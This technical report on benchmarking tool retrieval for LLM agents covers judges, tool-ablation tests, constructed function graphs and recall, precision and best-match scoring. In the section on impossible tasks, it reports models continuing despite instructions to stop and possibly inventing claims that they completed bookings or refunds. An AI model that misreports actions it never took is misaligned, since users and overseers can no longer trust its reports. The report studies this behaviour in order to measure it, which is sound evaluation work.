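5. Measure how well the two people agree, then have them discuss the differences. If they still disagree about an endpoint, the item is ambiguous and needs rewriting.
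6. Run the judge and count its errors separately for necessary and surplus endpoints.

The endpoints planted in step 3 should be easy to mistake for necessary ones. A judge will easily rule out an endpoint that lists invoices when the query is to book an appointment, but may find E harder to rule out when the query asks for a text. F is unsuitable as a surplus endpoint for the clinic's original query because it can replace D and S. A few such substitutes are still useful as a separate test, in which a judge that follows the definition should mark D, S and F all as unnecessary.

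*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, is a good precedent for step 4. Its three annotators labelled 100 attempts independently, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and received the same prompts and information as the judges. If annotators know more about an API than its specification contains, some of their disagreement with the judge will reflect that knowledge rather than the judge's mistakes.

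Kappa corrects the agreement in step 5 for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the two people agree that 150 endpoints are necessary and 34 are not, and disagree on the other 16, with each person calling 8 of those necessary. Their observed agreement is 184 out of 200, or 92%. Each called 79% of the endpoints necessary, so they would agree by chance on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.76. The raw 92% overstates how reliable the labels are, because most of the endpoints are necessary and two careless labellers would often agree.

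An error rate needs an interval to show how much it could vary by chance. The Wilson interval works well for small rates. With an observed error rate p in n verdicts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 errors in 200 verdicts, the error rate p is 5%, with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. If errors are independent, the probability that all seven verdicts are correct could be from 52% to 82%. With 50 errors in 1,000 verdicts, the interval for p would narrow to 3.8% to 6.5%.

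These intervals are somewhat too narrow if errors cluster within queries, because 200 verdicts on 40 queries then contain less information than 200 verdicts on 200 separate queries. To allow for this, a program can draw 40 queries at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the error rate from their verdicts. After a few thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the error rates gives a more realistic interval.

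The overall rate can also obscure the most important weakness. If all 10 errors were on the 40 surplus endpoints, the judge would be right in 95% of its verdicts but would miss a quarter of the surplus endpoints (interval 14% to 40%). A query with one surplus target would then pass 25% of the time, or 58% of the time if it had three attempts and the rewrites didn't help. A builder should therefore set a limit for each type of error as well as for the total.

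If the judge isn't accurate enough, asking it three times and taking the majority verdict may help. If its errors were independent, this would raise an accuracy of 95% to 99.3% per verdict, and the chance that seven verdicts are all correct from 70% to 95%. But the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, so three different models are better. Their disagreements also show which verdicts a person should check. *RideWay* used a panel of three judges to decide whether agents had completed their tasks. The panel's verdicts matched a human's 93.4% of the time when they were unanimous and 78.6% when they were split.

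Calibration measures the judge's accuracy, but the accuracy of the finished benchmark also depends on the quality of the drafts and the number of rewrites. The builder should therefore have people check a random sample of the accepted queries without telling them the target sets. If they found 5 wrong target sets among 100 queries, the confidence interval for the error rate would be 2.2% to 11.2%. A benchmark of 550 queries would then have between 12 and 62 wrong answer keys, enough to change the order of two systems with similar scores.

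## Checking necessity by running tasks or by constructing them

A judge only predicts whether a system could complete a task without a particular endpoint. If the tools work, a builder can test this by running the task without that endpoint. The builder can also invent functions that depend on each other so that no call can be skipped.

One genuine success without an endpoint proves that the endpoint is unnecessary, but a failure without it is weaker evidence that the endpoint is necessary, because the system may have failed for some other reason.

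### Tools that every successful run used

Cheng, Cai and colleagues made their impossible tasks with a program called FeasiGen, which starts from existing benchmarks and goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task with all its tools.
2. The program keeps the traces of the successful runs and lists the tools in each.
3. It treats the tools that appear in every list as critical.
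4. It removes all the critical tools at once, which should make the task impossible.

The program turned 2,327 tasks from four benchmarks into 1,036 impossible ones. The benchmarks included StableToolBench and τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

Suppose that, for the clinic's original query, one model calls P, D, S, A and M, and the other two call P, F, A and M. The common tools are P, A and M, which are exactly the indispensable endpoints. But if all three models call P, F, A and M, the common tools also include F, even though D and S could replace it.

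In general, the tools common to all successful runs include every indispensable tool, because no run can succeed without it. They may also include tools that the models just happened to share. Cheng, Cai and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that one model's trace may lack a critical tool. Such a tool is not indispensable by the definition used here, because a model succeeded without it.

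Models' habits are one reason the common set contains unnecessary tools. Suppose each of three models looks up an appointment after booking it in 80% of runs. If their choices are independent, the lookup appears in all three traces 51% of the time and seems critical. With ten runs, this falls to 11%. But if the models look up the appointment in 98% of runs, the lookup still appears in all ten traces 82% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind therefore does little to rule out tools they call out of strong habit.

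Such habits are common, at least in agents that work with images. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares what two such agents solve with tools to what similar systems solve without them. In most groups of tasks, only a handful or a few dozen questions required tools. Many of the tool calls just confirmed something or contributed nothing.

The method also depends on the successful runs having actually succeeded, and the published figures raise a doubt about this. FeasiGen is supposed to keep only tasks that all three models solved, and it produced 107 impossible tasks from τ-bench's 165. Yet in the later evaluation, GPT-5.5 solved only 32 of the 165 original tasks (19.4%), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 27. Different settings might explain the gap, but if some runs counted as successes actually failed, their traces could lack an indispensable tool.

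### Why an impossible task doesn't prove that each tool is necessary

Two annotators independently judged whether the remaining tools could still complete each of the 283 sampled tasks. They agreed on 95.8% of the tasks and settled the other 12 by discussion. They confirmed that 268 tasks were impossible (94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.4% to 96.8%).

Cohen's kappa was only 0.66, mainly because nearly all the tasks were impossible. Of the 15 tasks that failed the check, eight still had a tool that could do the job. In one, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine.

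These results support the claim that the tasks are impossible, but not that every removed tool is necessary. Cheng, Cai and colleagues concede this for tasks that lost several tools, because the annotators judged each group of tools as a whole. In the clinic example, removing both F and S makes the original query impossible, since nothing else can supply a slot number, but neither is necessary on its own because the other can replace it.

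Removing a group of tools makes a task impossible if every minimal sufficient set contains at least one tool from the group. Different sets can contain different tools from the group, whereas an indispensable tool is in every set.

This difference disappears for tasks that lost only one tool. The sample had 187 of these, and the annotators confirmed 176, which is good evidence that the tools removed from those 176 tasks were necessary. The other 96 tasks lost several tools each, and the annotators confirmed 92 of them. To find out which of those tools were necessary, someone would have to repeat the check for each tool with only that tool removed.

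### When a model answers anyway

Nine models were then given the impossible tasks, with instructions to reply with "STOP" if a required tool was missing and not to use their own knowledge instead. On average across the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%.

Splitting the work between two models, one to plan the task and one to carry out the plan, reduced this error. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on 2.6% as the planner for GPT-OSS-120B. But the researchers didn't test these pairs on possible tasks, and a system that always stopped would have scored a perfect 0%.

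Cheng, Cai and colleagues report between 223 (GPT-5.5) and 678 (Qwen3.5-9B) correct answers per model among the runs that continued, but their table probably counts every such run, whether or not its answer was right. For every model and benchmark, the reported count equals the number of tasks on which the model continued. By this count, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 106 of the 107 impossible τ-bench tasks, although it completed only 17% of the original tasks with all the tools.

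This also affects the 100 supposedly correct answers discussed earlier. In 91 of them, the model called none of the required tools. The researchers attributed this to memorized benchmarks, which is possible, but several other causes would produce the same traces, and a builder can test for each.

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The model memorized the answer | Replace the names and values in the task with new ones. The correct answers should disappear. |
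| The model can do the tool's work itself, such as a calculation | Use new values. The answers should stay correct. |
| The query already contains the missing value | Delete the value from the query. |
| The model invented an answer and a lenient check accepted it | Compare the answer with the true result, or look for the booking or refund it reports. |

The last explanation fits τ-bench best, because a model can't change an order or a reservation from memory, though it can generate a false claim that it did.

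In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test like the one in the first row on an agent that answers questions about databases by writing SQL queries. One of its tools, the translator, turns a request in business terms into SQL and is the only tool that shows the agent the real table and column names. With the translator, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 80.0% of 135 questions correctly. Without it, the agent still answered 76.8% correctly.

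The databases are public, so the model could have memorized their names. It could also have guessed them, because they resemble the business terms. The researchers copied the databases and replaced the names with meaningless ones such as "c_06e4c", leaving the data unchanged. Success without the translator fell to 22.2%, while success with it barely changed, at 79.0%. Most of the earlier successes without the translator had therefore depended on guessing or remembering names. The remaining ones came from examples in the documentation that contained the new names. On the 24 questions where no such name was visible, the agent failed in all 72 attempts.

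Renaming stops a model from relying on either memory or guessing, so it can't separate the two. To separate them, a builder could write a new database with natural names. A model that succeeds there must be guessing well, because it can't have seen the database before.

### Removing one tool at a time

A more direct test is to remove one tool and see whether a system can still complete the task. Giving the system only the other target endpoints tests whether the tool is necessary within the target set, while giving it the rest of the catalogue tests whether any other tools can replace it.

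Traces of successful runs can reduce the number of endpoints to test. If a system books Ana Ruiz's appointment and texts her using only P, F, A and M, then D, S, E and I are unnecessary relative to the catalogue, and only the four endpoints it used still need testing. When the builder removes F, a capable system should succeed by using D and S instead, so only P, A and M could still be necessary. Live API-Bench also runs its recorded solutions, but with all their calls in place, which tests sufficiency, not necessity.

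*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) applies single-tool removal to an agent that answers questions about images and videos. The agent has tools for tasks such as reading text, outlining objects and tracking them from frame to frame. Zhou disabled one tool at a time and kept the model, its settings and its budget the same. When the agent called the disabled tool, it got an empty result and had to rely on its other tools.

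Across six benchmarks, disabling a tool lowered the average score by between 0.1 and 2.1 points. The largest drop came from disabling the text reader on questions about infographics. These averages show which tools help with which kinds of question, but not which individual questions need them. A two-point drop could mean that the tool is essential for 2% of questions or slightly useful for many more.

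Zhou also labels individual questions as requiring a tool. A question requires the text reader, for instance, if its answer appears in the image's text and covering that text changes the answer. This shows that the answer depends on the text, but not that the question requires the tool, because the underlying model can see the image and may be able to read the text itself.

With an API, it is also safer to test necessity by removing the endpoint from the catalogue before the run starts than by making it return an empty result. An empty list from P would indicate that the clinic has no patient called Ana Ruiz, so the system might stop looking for another route.

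### How many failures are enough

A system can fail a task by chance, so a single failure after removing a tool is weak evidence that the task requires that tool. Khoeurn and colleagues ran the same agent on the same questions several times, and between any two runs 19 to 20% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

If a system fails all n runs without a tool, its true success rate could still be as high as

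1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at 95% confidence, assuming that the runs are independent.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

Ten failures without the tool are stronger evidence that it is necessary if the same system succeeds nearly every time with it. If the system usually fails with the tool as well, the task is too hard for it and the comparison can't show whether the tool is necessary. Ten runs for each of five targets come to 50 runs per query, or 27,500 for a benchmark with 550 queries. The builder also has to reset the services after each run, because the clinic's earliest free slot is no longer free once a system has booked it.

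Average accuracy can suggest that tools are a hindrance even when a task needs one. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports the effect of removing all tools from agents in two harnesses, the programs that run a model's tool-calling loop. Accuracy mostly fell in one harness and mostly rose in the other. In one case, the agent attempted each of 30 problems from a mathematics competition four times. It gave 104 correct answers with tools and 116 without them. However, it solved every problem at least once with tools, whereas without them it failed all four attempts at one problem and solved the other 29 every time. The problem it failed may have needed a tool, but four failures are weak evidence, so more runs on it would be worthwhile.

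A builder can also simulate removing a tool by deleting its output from a recorded trace. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) compares this with running the chain again without the tool. The two methods' scores for each tool's contribution had a correlation of 0.91. Deleting the output takes less computation and needs no working service, but it leaves the later results in place. If a builder deleted only P's output from the clinic's trace, the trace would still contain a successful booking, which A could not have made without the patient number from P. Running the chain again without P would expose this dependence.

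### When a tool is necessary only for what it reveals

Many endpoints both perform an action and reveal information, so removing an endpoint takes away both the action and the information. Khoeurn and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the translator with a lookup that returned the real table and column behind each business term but wrote no SQL.

| Success with Gemini 3.1 Pro | With translator | With lookup instead | With neither |
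|---|---|---|---|
| 135 questions, original names | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| 135 questions, meaningless names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% |
| 197 questions, second database system | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% |

With meaningless names, removing the translator nearly ruins the agent's performance, but the agent does better with the lookup, so it needed the names and not the translation. The researchers call such a tool "necessary, not unique". In this report's terms, the translator was close to necessary relative to the original pool and became unnecessary once the pool included the lookup.

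A removal test covers only substitutes that are already in the catalogue. It can't show that a simpler endpoint that hasn't been built yet would serve just as well. This limitation matters for any benchmark that a company might use to decide which endpoints to offer.

### Building tasks in which every call is necessary

The second alternative to a judge is to build necessity into the tasks. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) does this with FuncBenchGen, a program that generates invented functions and a graph with arrows from each function to those that use its output. The model receives a list of the functions but not the graph, and has to find the value of one target variable, starting from values in the query.

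Here is an example with five functions. The query gives the value of a as 731 and asks for t.

| Function | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| kob | a = 731 | b = 204 |
| yep | b | c = 918 |
| dal | b | d = 356 |
| mur | c | e = 647 |
| tiv | d and e | t = 582 |

The model calls kob with 731 and gets 204. It passes 204 to yep, which returns 918, and to dal, which returns 356. It then passes 918 to mur, which returns 647. Finally, it passes 356 and 647 to tiv, which returns the answer, 582.

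A function returns the correct value only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random wrong number without an error message. Working backwards shows that all five functions are necessary. Only tiv returns t, and it needs d and e. Only dal returns d, and only mur returns e. The function mur gets its input only from yep, and both yep and dal need the output of kob. The five functions are therefore the only minimal sufficient set, and no judge has to confirm this.

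The argument requires that each value has a single source. FuncBenchGen ensures this by labeling every variable with an invented type and a unique invented subtype, such as "type_beo with subtype_dej". The model has to use these labels to match one function's output to another's input, because the variables' names don't match.

### GPT-5's results and the effect of distractors

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models in 2025. The results below are averages over graphs of different shapes, with up to 40 irrelevant functions added.

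| Required functions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.5% | 46.5% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 14.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |

Several generations of models have been released since, so these figures are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The code is public, so a builder can generate new graphs and repeat the test.

The shape of the graph mattered as well as its size. With ten required functions, GPT-5 succeeded nearly 90% of the time when nine of them fed directly into the last one. When the longest chain had four to eight steps, GPT-5 succeeded less than 30% of the time.

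The irrelevant functions were of two kinds. Connected distractors accept the output of a required function but return a value that no required function can use. In the example, a sixth function might take b and return such a number. Disconnected distractors have no link to the required functions. For most models, connected distractors hurt performance more. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none. In one failed run, GPT-5 called a connected distractor and passed its output to a required function, although it had already obtained the correct value from another call.

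Connected distractors make the search harder. Unlike similar endpoints in a real API, such as F, they can't create a second correct answer, because their outputs have their own subtypes.

Many of the failures were due to poor tracking of variable values. In 79.6% of GPT-5's faulty calls, it used a variable whose value it had not yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. When the researchers added a list of all the values found so far to every result, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five required functions and connected distractors. A model can therefore score low on FuncBenchGen even if it can work out which functions it needs.

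### Could a model guess a value and skip a call?

All values in FuncBenchGen are random three-digit numbers. If they range from 100 to 999, a model that guesses the final answer has a 1 in 900 (0.11%) chance of being correct.

Guessing an intermediate value is slightly more promising. In the example, a model could skip yep and mur by calling kob and dal, then trying tiv with 356 and different guesses for e. Maekawa and colleagues limit the number of calls to twice the minimum. The limit here is ten, so eight calls would remain for guessing.

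But a wrong guess also returns a three-digit number, so the model can't tell from a single call whether it guessed right. If the program draws a new random number for each wrong call, the model could try every guess twice and look for a result that repeats. Eight calls allow four guesses, so the chance of guessing right is 4 in 900, or 0.44%. Without the limit on calls, this method would find e after about 900 calls on average.

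Guessing therefore can't explain a noticeable part of GPT-5's 72.5%. The recorded calls support this, since GPT-5-mini's successful runs averaged 5.0, 10.0 and 20.0 calls for the three sizes, exactly the number required. A builder who wants to allow unlimited calls can use long random identifiers instead of three-digit numbers.

### Applying the design to realistic endpoints

This certainty comes at the expense of realism. The functions in FuncBenchGen have no meaning, so the test can't show whether a model understands that booking an appointment requires a patient number. The model also has to find a variable rather than interpret a user's request.

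A builder can get some of that certainty with a realistic API by writing a small program that imitates the service. For the clinic, the program would give patients and slots random identifiers, and endpoint A would accept only valid ones. If the builder also removed endpoint F, a system could get a slot number only from endpoint S. The builder can automatically check from the response schemas that each required value has only one source, if the schemas name the values consistently.

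This check doesn't cover endpoints at the end of a chain. No other endpoint uses the output of M, so M is necessary only because the query asks for a text message. Someone still has to check that the query's wording rules out an email, and the imitation service should record which messages the system sent.

### Comparing the four methods

The costs below are for a query with five targets. Imitation services can replace live ones wherever a method needs working tools.

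| Method | Cost per query | Needs live APIs? | Realism | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | About nine model calls per attempt, including writing the query | No | Suits any query | Nothing by itself. It gives a prediction that is as reliable as the judge. |
| Common tools in successful traces | At least three successful runs | Yes, or an imitation | High if the tasks are real | Tools outside the common set are unnecessary. Those inside it may be habits or shared routes. |
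| Removing one tool at a time | About 50 runs, with ten per target | Yes, or an imitation | High if the tasks are real | A success proves the tool unnecessary. Repeated failures make it likely that the tested system needs the tool. |
| Construction | Very little once the generator works | No, because the program supplies the functions | Low with meaningless functions, higher with an imitation service | Every required function is indispensable, if each value has one source and is too hard to guess. |

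## Scoring a system against the target endpoints

A system's score against the target set depends on how the tester treats missing, extra and substitute endpoints, so the same answer can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### Four ways to compare an answer with the targets

Let T be the target set for a query and R the set of endpoints that the system returns. Recall is the share of the targets that the system found, and precision is the share of its answer that consists of targets:

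recall = |R ∩ T| / |T|

precision = |R ∩ T| / |R|

Here |R ∩ T| is the number of endpoints in both R and T. Two other measures give the system a score of either 1 or 0. Exact match gives 1 if R and T are identical. Complete retrieval gives 1 if R contains every target, even if R also contains other endpoints.

The target set for the clinic's query is {P, D, S, A, M}.

| Endpoints returned | Recall | Precision | Complete retrieval | Exact match |
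|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, S, A, M | 100% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| P, D, S, A, M, E, I | 100% | 71% | Yes | No |
| P, D, S, A | 80% | 100% | No | No |
| All eight | 100% | 63% | Yes | No |

Extra endpoints take up space in the input and can distract the model making the calls, but a missing endpoint can make the task impossible. In the third row, the system has 80% recall and perfect precision, yet none of the endpoints it returned can text Ana Ruiz. For this reason, *Data-Efficient Massive Tool Retrieval* (2024) introduced complete retrieval alongside recall, under the name Sufficiency@k, where k is the length of the returned list. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same measure and calls it completeness at k.

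Complete retrieval can be far lower than recall. If a search has an 84% chance of finding each of five targets, independently of the others, it finds all five only 42% of the time. Without independence, an average recall of 84% could mean complete retrieval on anywhere from 20% to 84% of five-target queries. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), a large benchmark for finding tools, every search model had recall below 52% and complete retrieval below 35% in the first ten results.

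The gap affects the model that uses the search results. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 1,228 tools from ten domains, such as travel and finance. Many of its target sets come with two queries, one direct and one indirect. For the indirect queries, a search that returned 20 tools from the right domain had a recall of 57.8%. When Claude 4 chose from those results, it picked exactly the right tools for 2.8% of the queries, compared with 44.5% when it could see all the tools in the domain.

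However, all-or-nothing measures are more sensitive to mistakes in the target set. If one of five targets is unnecessary, a system that leaves it out loses 20 points of recall but gets no credit for complete retrieval. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* runs this risk when it scores searches on MCP-Bench, because it derives the target sets from the tools named in each task's detailed description, and some of those tools may be unnecessary.

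The tester also has to decide how to average recall across queries. Suppose a system finds both targets of one query and four of the eight targets of another. Its average recall per query is 75%, but it found only six of the ten targets overall, or 60%. Averaging per query weights every query equally, while pooling the targets gives more weight to queries with more targets.

### What a list of fixed length can score

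Embedding-based search systems usually return the k endpoints most similar to the query, with k fixed in advance. The choice of k therefore limits the scores a system can get.

If a query has five targets, a list of k endpoints contains at most five of them, so precision can't exceed 5/k when k is 5 or more. A useful low baseline is a program that picks k endpoints at random from a catalogue of 50. It finds each target with probability k/50, and on average a tenth of its picks are targets. The probability that it finds all five is C(k, 5) / C(50, 5).

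| k | Highest possible precision | Random precision | Random recall | Random complete retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 10% | 10% | Below 0.001% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 25% | 10% | 40% | 0.7% |

A recall of 40% at k = 20 is therefore no better than chance, while a precision of 25% is perfect.

SOCBench-D's target sets vary in size, which also affects the limits on recall and precision. At k = 5, a search can't find all the targets of a query with seven, and it must return at least two superfluous endpoints for a query with three. If target sizes follow the benchmark's normal distribution, with ordinary rounding and no empty sets, even a perfect search would average about 89% recall and 85% precision at k = 5.

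Pesl and colleagues treat the eleven sectors as independent datasets, so the search for a health-care query's targets covers only health-care endpoints. If it covered all 550 endpoints in a benchmark instance, choosing k = 20 endpoints at random would find only 3.6% of the targets on average.

A real assistant with access to many services would first have to work out which sector a request belongs to. He et al. tested the effect of a similar restriction with three embedding models. Searching all the tools rather than only those in the right domain lowered recall by 4.5 to 6.8 points for direct queries and 10.3 to 12.4 points for indirect ones. SOCBench-D's scores would probably also fall if systems had to search across sectors, although services from different sectors may be fairly easy to tell apart.

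### Which search methods did best on SOCBench-D

Pesl and colleagues tested three embedding models at k = 5, 10 and 20. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large is proprietary. Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 is a leading open model, and BGE-small is an open model that runs on a laptop. The researchers combined these models with several ways of splitting OpenAPI files into pieces, each of which gets its own embedding:

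- Cutting a file into pieces of fixed length, or using a standard splitter for JSON files, without regard to where one endpoint ends and the next begins.
- Cutting the file by endpoint, sometimes with shortened content. For example, one version leaves out the request body and examples, and another keeps only the main fields, such as the path and description.
- Cutting the file by endpoint and having a language model write a summary of each endpoint, or a query that the endpoint could answer. The system computes the embedding from this new text but still returns the original specification.

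They also adapted CRAFT, which searches by summary, name and description and keeps the endpoints that at least two of these searches return.

The length of the list, k, mattered most. The ten best combinations for recall all used k = 20, and the ten best for precision all used k = 5. Much of this is arithmetic. A search's top 20 results include its top 5, so recall can't fall as k rises.

Pesl and colleagues recommend the largest practical k. On SOCBench-D, that means returning every endpoint, since at k = 50 every method has 100% recall and the endpoint text takes up only about 7,800 tokens. A benchmark needs a larger catalogue to show whether retrieval is worth using.

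The embedding model had a smaller effect. At k = 20, Nvidia's model had a higher median recall than OpenAI's with every way of splitting by endpoint, and OpenAI's always beat BGE-small. Nvidia's model with summaries had the highest recall and the highest precision, though at different values of k.

Splitting by endpoint also worked better overall than ignoring the boundaries between endpoints, but the comparison isn't quite fair because k counts pieces rather than endpoints. One piece can cover several endpoints, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Several pieces can also belong to the same endpoint, which leaves fewer endpoints in the answer. A fairer test would have every method return the same number of distinct endpoints.

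### Plain retrieval and the Discovery Agent

Plain retrieval with OpenAI's embedding model and summaries had a recall of 84% at k = 20. At that recall, the average list for a query with five targets would contain about four targets and sixteen other endpoints, for a precision of about 21%.

The Discovery Agent filters the results of its separate searches. Because it can return fewer than 20 endpoints, the 25% limit doesn't apply to it, and its precision was higher. When each search returned 20 endpoints, its recall was lower than plain retrieval's because it filtered out some targets.

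When each search returned all the endpoints, the agent's recall was 87%, slightly better than the 84% of plain retrieval. Keeping every endpoint would have given a recall of 100%, but the agent discarded about one in eight of the targets. These experiments date from early 2025, and current models would probably discard fewer.

The agent also costs more, because it needs a language model for each query, while embedding searches cost a fraction of a cent. Pesl and colleagues suggest that plain retrieval with summaries and a larger k may be the practical choice. That depends on how well the model that receives the endpoints handles superfluous ones, which recall and precision don't measure.

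All these scores come from queries whose wording closely follows their target endpoints. He and colleagues used direct and indirect queries with the same targets, so their results show how much such wording can help. With their best search model, recall within the right domain was 94.5% for direct queries and 57.8% for indirect ones. SOCBench-D's 84% may therefore be a poor guide to performance on vaguer requests.

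### Why precision is lower on RestBench

On RestBench, plain retrieval with summaries had similar recall to that on SOCBench-D but lower precision. The agent again improved precision but lowered recall. BGE-small was clearly the weakest embedding model, and neither of the other two was consistently better than the other.

The lower precision doesn't necessarily mean the searches were worse, because RestBench's target sets are smaller. They average about 2.3 endpoints for TMDB and 2.6 for Spotify, based on the path lengths Song and colleagues report. Even a perfect search could therefore reach a precision of only about 45% for TMDB and 51% for Spotify at k = 5, and 11% and 13% at k = 20. These limits are roughly half those of SOCBench-D.

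To compare precision across benchmarks, a tester can divide it by the highest possible value. The tester can also set k to the number of targets for each query, which makes recall and precision equal and gives a perfect search 100%. Setting k this way works only for measuring the search, since a system in real use doesn't have that number.

### A significance test with the wrong conclusion

Pesl and colleagues' table contradicts their conclusion that, across all sectors, there is no significant difference between the ways of splitting a file by endpoint.

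The researchers used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each set of results and compares their average ranks. Its p-value is the probability of finding differences at least this large if the methods were equally good. A small p-value is evidence that the methods differ, and they used the usual threshold of 0.05.

The table has a p-value for each combination of embedding model and k. For all sectors together, all nine values round to 0.00 (below 0.005), so every difference is significant. In the tests of single sectors, 75 of the 99 values are below 0.05.

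The researchers most likely read the test backwards. They put values above 0.05 in bold and write that there are differences in some sectors but that these "average out over all domains". That description fits the table only if a large p-value indicates a difference. In fact, combining the sectors gives the test more data, so it can detect differences that it missed in single sectors. The table could also contain a printing error, which anyone could check by rerunning the test with the public code and data.

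Pesl and colleagues' advice to use the simplest way of splitting by endpoint may still be reasonable, because the average recalls were close. The Friedman test measures how consistently methods differ, not the size of the difference. A method that was always half a point better could produce a tiny p-value and still not be worth extra effort. The researchers also report no significant difference on RestBench, but they give no p-values, so the same mistake could affect that result.

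Their figures for the variation in recall also conflict. One chart for k = 20 has error bars of 13 to 25%, while another gives a standard deviation of about 3% for the same k. The description of the method suggests that the larger figures may combine results for all three values of k, which would make them much larger because recall depends so strongly on k.

### How a correct answer loses marks

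Because of F, the clinic's query has a second correct answer, {P, F, A, M}. It contains three of the five endpoints in the target set {P, D, S, A, M}, so its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/5, and it fails exact match and complete retrieval. A system that returns {P, D, S, A} gets higher precision (1) and recall (4/5), even though it can't finish the task because it can't send the text.

The remedy is to record several correct sets and score the answer against the one it matches best. If L is the returned list, 𝒞 the collection of recorded sets and m a measure such as recall, then

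best-match score = the largest value of m(L, C) for any C in 𝒞

| Endpoints returned | Recall against {P, D, S, A, M} | Recall against {P, F, A, M} | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, F, A, M | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| P, D, S, A | 80% | 50% | 80% |

Best-match scoring works particularly well with complete retrieval. If the builder has recorded every minimal sufficient set, an answer passes exactly when its endpoints are sufficient for the query.

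*AgentSearchBench* (2026) gives credit for substitutes differently. It divides a task into subtasks and counts a list as complete if it contains at least one relevant tool for each. In the clinic example, F would satisfy the subtask of finding a slot. But if the benchmark also listed S as relevant to that subtask, {P, S, A, M} would pass, even though S can't be used without a doctor's number from D. Recording whole sets of endpoints, rather than relevant tools for each subtask, avoids this problem.

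*ETOM* (2025), a benchmark for MCP tools, groups tools that have the same function. It uses an embedding model to find similar tools and a language model to compare them in pairs. It then searches for more candidates with the actual queries, has a language model select the ones that work, and adds a human check. This produced 95 groups. The groups cover cases where one tool replaces another, but not cases where one tool replaces two, as F does.

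### How ToolEX finds substitutes

*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied best-match scoring to Tool-DE, an existing benchmark of 7,360 queries, each with one target set. One query is for a list of historical events on a certain date. Five tools in the catalogue can provide it, but Tool-DE accepts only one.

Their program, ToolEX, looks for substitutes in three stages:

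1. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits the query into smaller requests, one for each target tool. It describes what each tool does without naming it.
2. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, finds the 20 most similar tools for each small request. GPT-4o-mini compares each candidate with the original target and accepts it if it does the same job. When in doubt, it rejects the candidate.
3. The program combines the accepted tools, taking one for each small request. Claude Sonnet 5 then checks whether each combination covers the whole query.

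ToolEX found at least one substitute for 67.9% of the small requests. Counting the original target sets, the average query has 5.3 valid combinations, and 75.2% have more than one. Zhu and colleagues call the expanded benchmark ToolEq.

Because ToolEX looks for a replacement for each target separately, it would probably miss the clinic's second answer. It might accept F as a replacement for S, since both list free slots, but not for D, which lists doctors. It would then record {P, D, F, A, M}, in which D is unnecessary. A system that returned {P, F, A, M} would see its recall rise from 60% to 80%, but it would still fail complete retrieval. This weakness probably matters less on Tool-DE, where the average query has fewer than two targets, than on SOCBench-D.

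### How the scores changed

Zhu and colleagues compared eight general search models on the two benchmarks. Their main measure is NDCG@10, which also depends on the order of the first ten results. A target in position i adds 1 / log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the highest possible total. For instance, a list with its two targets in positions 1 and 3 gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points out of a possible 1.63, for a score of 0.92. Pesl and colleagues left out measures that depend on order because they assume that a later step removes the wrong endpoints.

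All eight models scored higher on ToolEq, by 4.6 to 8.5 points. Best-match scoring keeps the original target set and only adds alternatives, so no score could have fallen. The direction of the change is therefore not evidence that the added combinations are correct, and wrong combinations can also raise scores.

The effect on comparisons between models is more informative. The table compares the study's two Tool-Embed models, which had extra training on data from Tool-DE, with general models of the same size.

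| Average NDCG@10 | Tool-DE | ToolEq |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| Tool-Embed-0.6B | 49.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 |

The advantage of the extra training shrinks from 6.4 to 4.5 points for the smaller models and from 7.2 to 3.8 points for the larger ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that 30 to 47% of the apparent gain came from the original scoring. Their figures for recall in the first ten results imply larger reductions, of about 36% and 58%. A trained model may have learned which of several equivalent tools the benchmark counts as correct, which doesn't help a user.

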